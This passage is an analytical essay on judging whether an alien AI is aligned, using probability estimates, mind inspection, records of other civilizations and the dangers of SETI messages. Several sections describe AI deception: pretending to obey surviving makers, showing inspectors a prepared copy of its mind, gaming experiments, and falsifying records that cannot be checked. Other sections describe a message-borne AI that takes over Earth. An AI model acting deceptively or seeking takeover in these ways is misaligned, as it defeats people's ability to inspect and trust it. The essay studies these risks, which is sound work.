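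Miller and Turchin inadvertently supply a motive for the imitation. They want humanity to broadcast a message asking aliens to treat an AI more favourably if it has treated its creators well, and promising to apply the same rule to alien AIs. They hope this would give a misaligned AI on Earth a selfish reason to spare us. If older civilizations already follow such a rule, a machine without makers has a reason to pretend it still has them, and one with surviving makers might keep a few alive just to appear to have treated them well.

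This is why it matters that the makers *direct* the machine. The best sign would be that they changed their minds about something important and the machine complied, even though doing so set back its earlier plans. Independent evidence, such as signs of a living society on the makers' planet, would also help. Suppose researchers devised a test that real makers always pass and imitations pass one time in ten. The 0.55 would fall to 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.145, and a pass would raise the belief from 50% to about 85%, nearly as high as if there were no imitations.

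### Comparing machines and watching what they do

Two machines from unrelated makers would allow a comparison that is impossible with one. If both gathered energy and kept spare parts, that would show only instrumental convergence, because these behaviors are useful for almost any goal. To show that the machines shared values, researchers would have to find a common final goal, or at least a common norm with no practical use to either machine. They would also want to know that the machines had never been in contact, because a bargain could produce the same norm without shared values.

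Suppose two such machines would share a norm like this 60% of the time if advanced minds converge on values, and 5% of the time if they don't. Finding that they share it would have a likelihood ratio of 12 and raise a 10% belief in convergence to 57%. Finding that they don't would lower it to about 4.5%. If we instead expected 95% of pairs to share the norm under convergence, finding that they don't would lower the belief from 10% to 0.6%.

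Different goals in two highly capable machines would also support the no-correlation claim, and similar goals would count against it. Whatever their goals, a second quiet machine would be another example of an AI transition that had not led to expansion visible across space.

If we could observe only one machine, we would learn the most from how it acts when taking something would help it, require little of it and bring no punishment. Of the three people in the unattended shop, only Ana, who thinks theft is wrong, would reliably take nothing under those conditions.

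Suppose researchers worked out that 300,000 years ago the machine needed metal for repairs. The nearest source was a moon with microbes under its ice, and the machine spent ten extra years travelling to a barren one. If 80% of machines would do this when advanced minds share a concern for life, and 20% otherwise, the detour is four times as likely under shared values. It would raise a 10% belief in shared values to 31%, whereas a million years of general restraint raised it only to about 14%. If the machine had instead stripped the living moon, the belief would fall to under 3%. The 20% includes machines that wanted to study the microbes or were obeying a rule. It should also include machines that spared the moon because of powerful neighbours we don't know about.

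Loeb wants people to judge functioning machines by their conduct too. In his Scientific American article, he warns that first impressions can mislead, as the Trojan Horse did, and proposes studying what kind of data a probe seeks and then how it responds to what people do. The kind of data it seeks would be a modest clue. A machine that mapped only missile silos would look more worrying than one that recorded whale song, but many different goals could lead a machine to study either.

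Responses are better evidence because people can run experiments. For example, they could switch a light on and off at random times and see whether the machine's movements followed. Loeb adds that humanity should avoid sending mixed messages, which would make the response harder to interpret. If the machine left on a day when one country beamed a greeting at it and another aimed a weapon at it, nobody could tell which had made it leave.

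A machine that has studied humans for a long time may recognize an experiment and give whatever response suits it. Loeb also expects that people might need their own AI to make sense of the alien one. They would then be relying on a possibly misaligned AI to help decide whether advanced AI can be trusted.

### A mind open to inspection

Researchers who could read the machine's mind could observe its motives directly instead of inferring them from its behavior. They might find a strange final goal, which would confirm the possibility claim. They might also learn whether its makers built in its concern for others or it reached that concern by reasoning. If it reasoned its way there from an unrelated starting point, that would be the best single piece of evidence for moral discovery. Its memories might also show what its makers intended and what became of them.

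*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) argues that an imagined AI probe, the Ambassador, could read all the code of a more intelligent alien AI and still be unable to prove in general that the alien would behave safely. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", the theorem says that it can already prove X. A consistent system therefore can't prove in advance that everything it proves is true. The Ambassador could search for a proof that the alien program is safe, but it couldn't first establish, by the same methods, that finding such a proof would mean the program is safe.

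This rules out a general guarantee, but researchers can often prove things about particular programs. Even Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, accepts that people can verify a tic-tac-toe program from its source code. An alien superintelligence would be much harder to verify.

Researchers could learn a great deal without a proof. Suppose an inspection detects concern for others in 90% of the machines that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. On the earlier figures, a million years of restraint left a 29% chance that the machine was sparing Earth out of concern for others. A positive inspection would raise that to about 78%. Researchers would have to make sure that they were reading the machine's actual mind and not a copy it had prepared for visitors.

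### Records of other civilizations

A machine that has watched other planets for a million years may have kept records of the civilizations it found and how they ended. Such records could show how many civilizations failed, which people cannot learn by studying a single survivor.

Suppose the records cover 1,000 civilizations that reached their AI transition, and 100 survived it. Someone who started with the uniform prior would now estimate the success rate at 10.1%, and someone who started with the log-uniform prior would estimate it at 10.0%. If they knew only that at least one of the 1,000 had succeeded, their estimates would be 50% and 13%. With just 20 cases and five successes, they would be 27% and 24%. So a fairly short list of outcomes would largely settle a disagreement that learning of one survivor barely reduces.

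Records of what destroyed each civilization would be just as useful. Suppose that of 1,000 technological civilizations, 700 destroyed themselves before they built advanced AI, 200 were destroyed by their AI, and 100 survived. AI would have destroyed two thirds of the civilizations that built it, which would be very bad news for anyone about to build it. But it would account for only 22% of the 900 failures, because most of them would have happened earlier. If the records also described what the 200 AIs did afterwards, researchers could check the silence claim directly. They could also look for the failed attempts at friendly AI whose traces Miller and Felton expected astronomers to have noticed.

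The records might also cover goals. We would learn more about orthogonality and value convergence from notes on the goals of a hundred unrelated machines than from any amount of information about a single machine.

However, the records could have their own survivorship bias. Suppose the machine visits each planetary system once every 10,000 years, and a civilization that fails lasts 150 years after it develops radio, the middle of Garrett's suggested range. The machine would have a 1.5% chance of visiting during those 150 years. If 900 civilizations failed and 100 survived for a million years, the machine would have met all the survivors but only about 14 of the failures while they were alive. The success rate in its records would be 88%, but the true rate would be 10%. Researchers could correct for this if they knew how often the machine visited, or if it also searched for ruins.

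The machine may also have changed the civilizations it recorded. If it stops them from settling other stars, as the government in Hanson's scenario does, its list would show hardly any expansion, and people might mistake its policy for a law of nature. The records would also be less informative if the civilizations shared origins, as would a group of machines with shared origins.

The records might also be false, though people could test some of them. A machine that claimed to have watched Earth for a million years should have the dates of the ice ages right, and astronomers could look for ruins where the records placed them. If one entry in ten were false and researchers could check 30 entries chosen at random, they would have about a 96% chance of catching at least one falsehood. But a clever liar would falsify only the entries that nobody could check. A telescope might confirm that a city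 once stood on a distant planet without showing whether AI, war or disease had emptied it.

### Messages and their dangers

People would first have to understand what the machine was telling them. *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes a small trial of this. Busch wrote a 75-kilobit message for aliens, about as much data as a few pages of text, and Reddick worked out its meaning accurately in a blind test. That is encouraging, but both were human scientists who had learned the same physics. Many philosophers of language doubt that anyone can translate a language without sharing a context with its speakers or interacting with them. A machine that had listened to human broadcasts for a century would be easier to understand, since it could write to us in English.

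A friendly message from an alien machine would be almost no evidence that the machine is kind. If 80% of kind machines and 70% of deceitful ones would send one, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.14.

In *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, Turchin describes how senders too far away to visit might deceive us. A bright beacon draws astronomers' attention to a message. Pictures in the message teach its language, and the rest gives the design of a simple computer, a program to run on it and some bait. The bait might be cures for our diseases, power over our rivals, protection from an alien enemy or access to a galactic internet. The program is an AI that learns and improves itself, takes over Earth and uses it to transmit more copies of the message. The program can't easily infect our computers by itself, so someone has to run it, and Turchin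 thinks someone will if enough people receive the message. He admits that an offer of help could also be sincere.

Naudé expects harmful messages to outnumber honest ones because each success creates another transmitter. Suppose 99 civilizations broadcast honest greetings, one broadcasts a harmful message, and the number of harmful transmitters doubles every few thousand years. After ten doublings there are 1,024 harmful transmitters, which is 91% of the total, although only one of the original 100 civilizations set out to do harm. He adds that a hostile sender might transmit plans for a bomb disguised as something useful.

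Screening might not solve the problem. Hippke and Learned (2018) argue in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* that people may need computers to display and analyse a complex message, and that nobody can be certain such a message has been made safe. They conclude that anyone who wants to avoid the risk would have to destroy the message, whether it arrives by probe or by radio. A complete archive of a thousand civilizations would be the most informative thing the machine could offer, but it would also be very complex, so it might be among the most dangerous to open.

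This worry is somewhat weaker for a machine that is already here and could take Earth by force, since it has little need to trick us. It could still lie for other reasons, perhaps to keep its research undisturbed or to hide what it did to its makers. A machine that was weaker than it looked might also need to trick us into building something for it.

Testimony is more credible when people can check it without trusting the source, as they can with a mathematical proof, or when a liar would have no reason to give it. Miller and Turchin propose that humanity broadcast a warning now, telling aliens never to run or build anything based on later messages from Earth until they have verified that a malicious AI isn't in control here. An AI that wanted to spread by radio would be unlikely to send such a warning. If astronomers received one from another star, and decades later the same star sent an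 invitation to run a program, they would have good evidence that the senders had lost control of their AI. The warning alone would show only that the senders had feared losing control, or that a rival wanted to stop others from listening to them.

### When our own AI seems likely to fail

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that running an alien AI received in a message could be worth the risk for a civilization in enough trouble. As Miller and Turchin present it, the argument starts from the assumption that we are about to build a misaligned AI. If the aliens' AI is misaligned too, we are doomed regardless. If they succeeded in aligning theirs, it might be our only way to avoid extinction. Someone who didn't know in advance whether they would be born a human or an alien might prefer the aliens' friendly AI running Earth to our own AI destroying everyone here. In an earlier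 paper, *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, Turchin estimates the extinction risk from such messages at about 1%, but similarly thinks starting an alien AI may be reasonable if near-term extinction is otherwise very likely.

Christiano's argument is about what to do, but it depends on how much a message reveals about its senders. Let d be the chance that our own AI ends in disaster, and a the chance that the AI in the message comes from a civilization that succeeded. If any such AI would count as a good outcome for us, running it is the better gamble when

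a > 1 − d.

Soares guesses that the chance of catastrophe is one in three for aliens and about 90% for us, which seems to favour this. If two thirds of messages came from successful civilizations, a would be 67%, far above the 10% chance that we succeed by ourselves.

But the share of messages that come from successful civilizations may be much lower than the share of civilizations that succeed. If misaligned AIs are 100 times as likely as aligned ones to broadcast copies of themselves, the odds of 2 to 1 in favour of success become 2 to 100, and *a* falls to about 2%. On these figures, the gamble stops being worthwhile once misaligned AIs are more than 18 times as likely to broadcast. The senders' AI might also be friendly only to its own makers, which would lower *a* further for anyone who cares mainly about what happens to humans.

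Why we expect our own AI to fail also matters. If alignment is equally hard for everyone and only 10% of civilizations manage it, the senders are no more likely to have succeeded than we are. Running their program then gains us nothing, even before we account for which civilizations are likely to broadcast. Christiano's argument is much stronger for someone who, like Soares, thinks humanity is handling alignment unusually badly.
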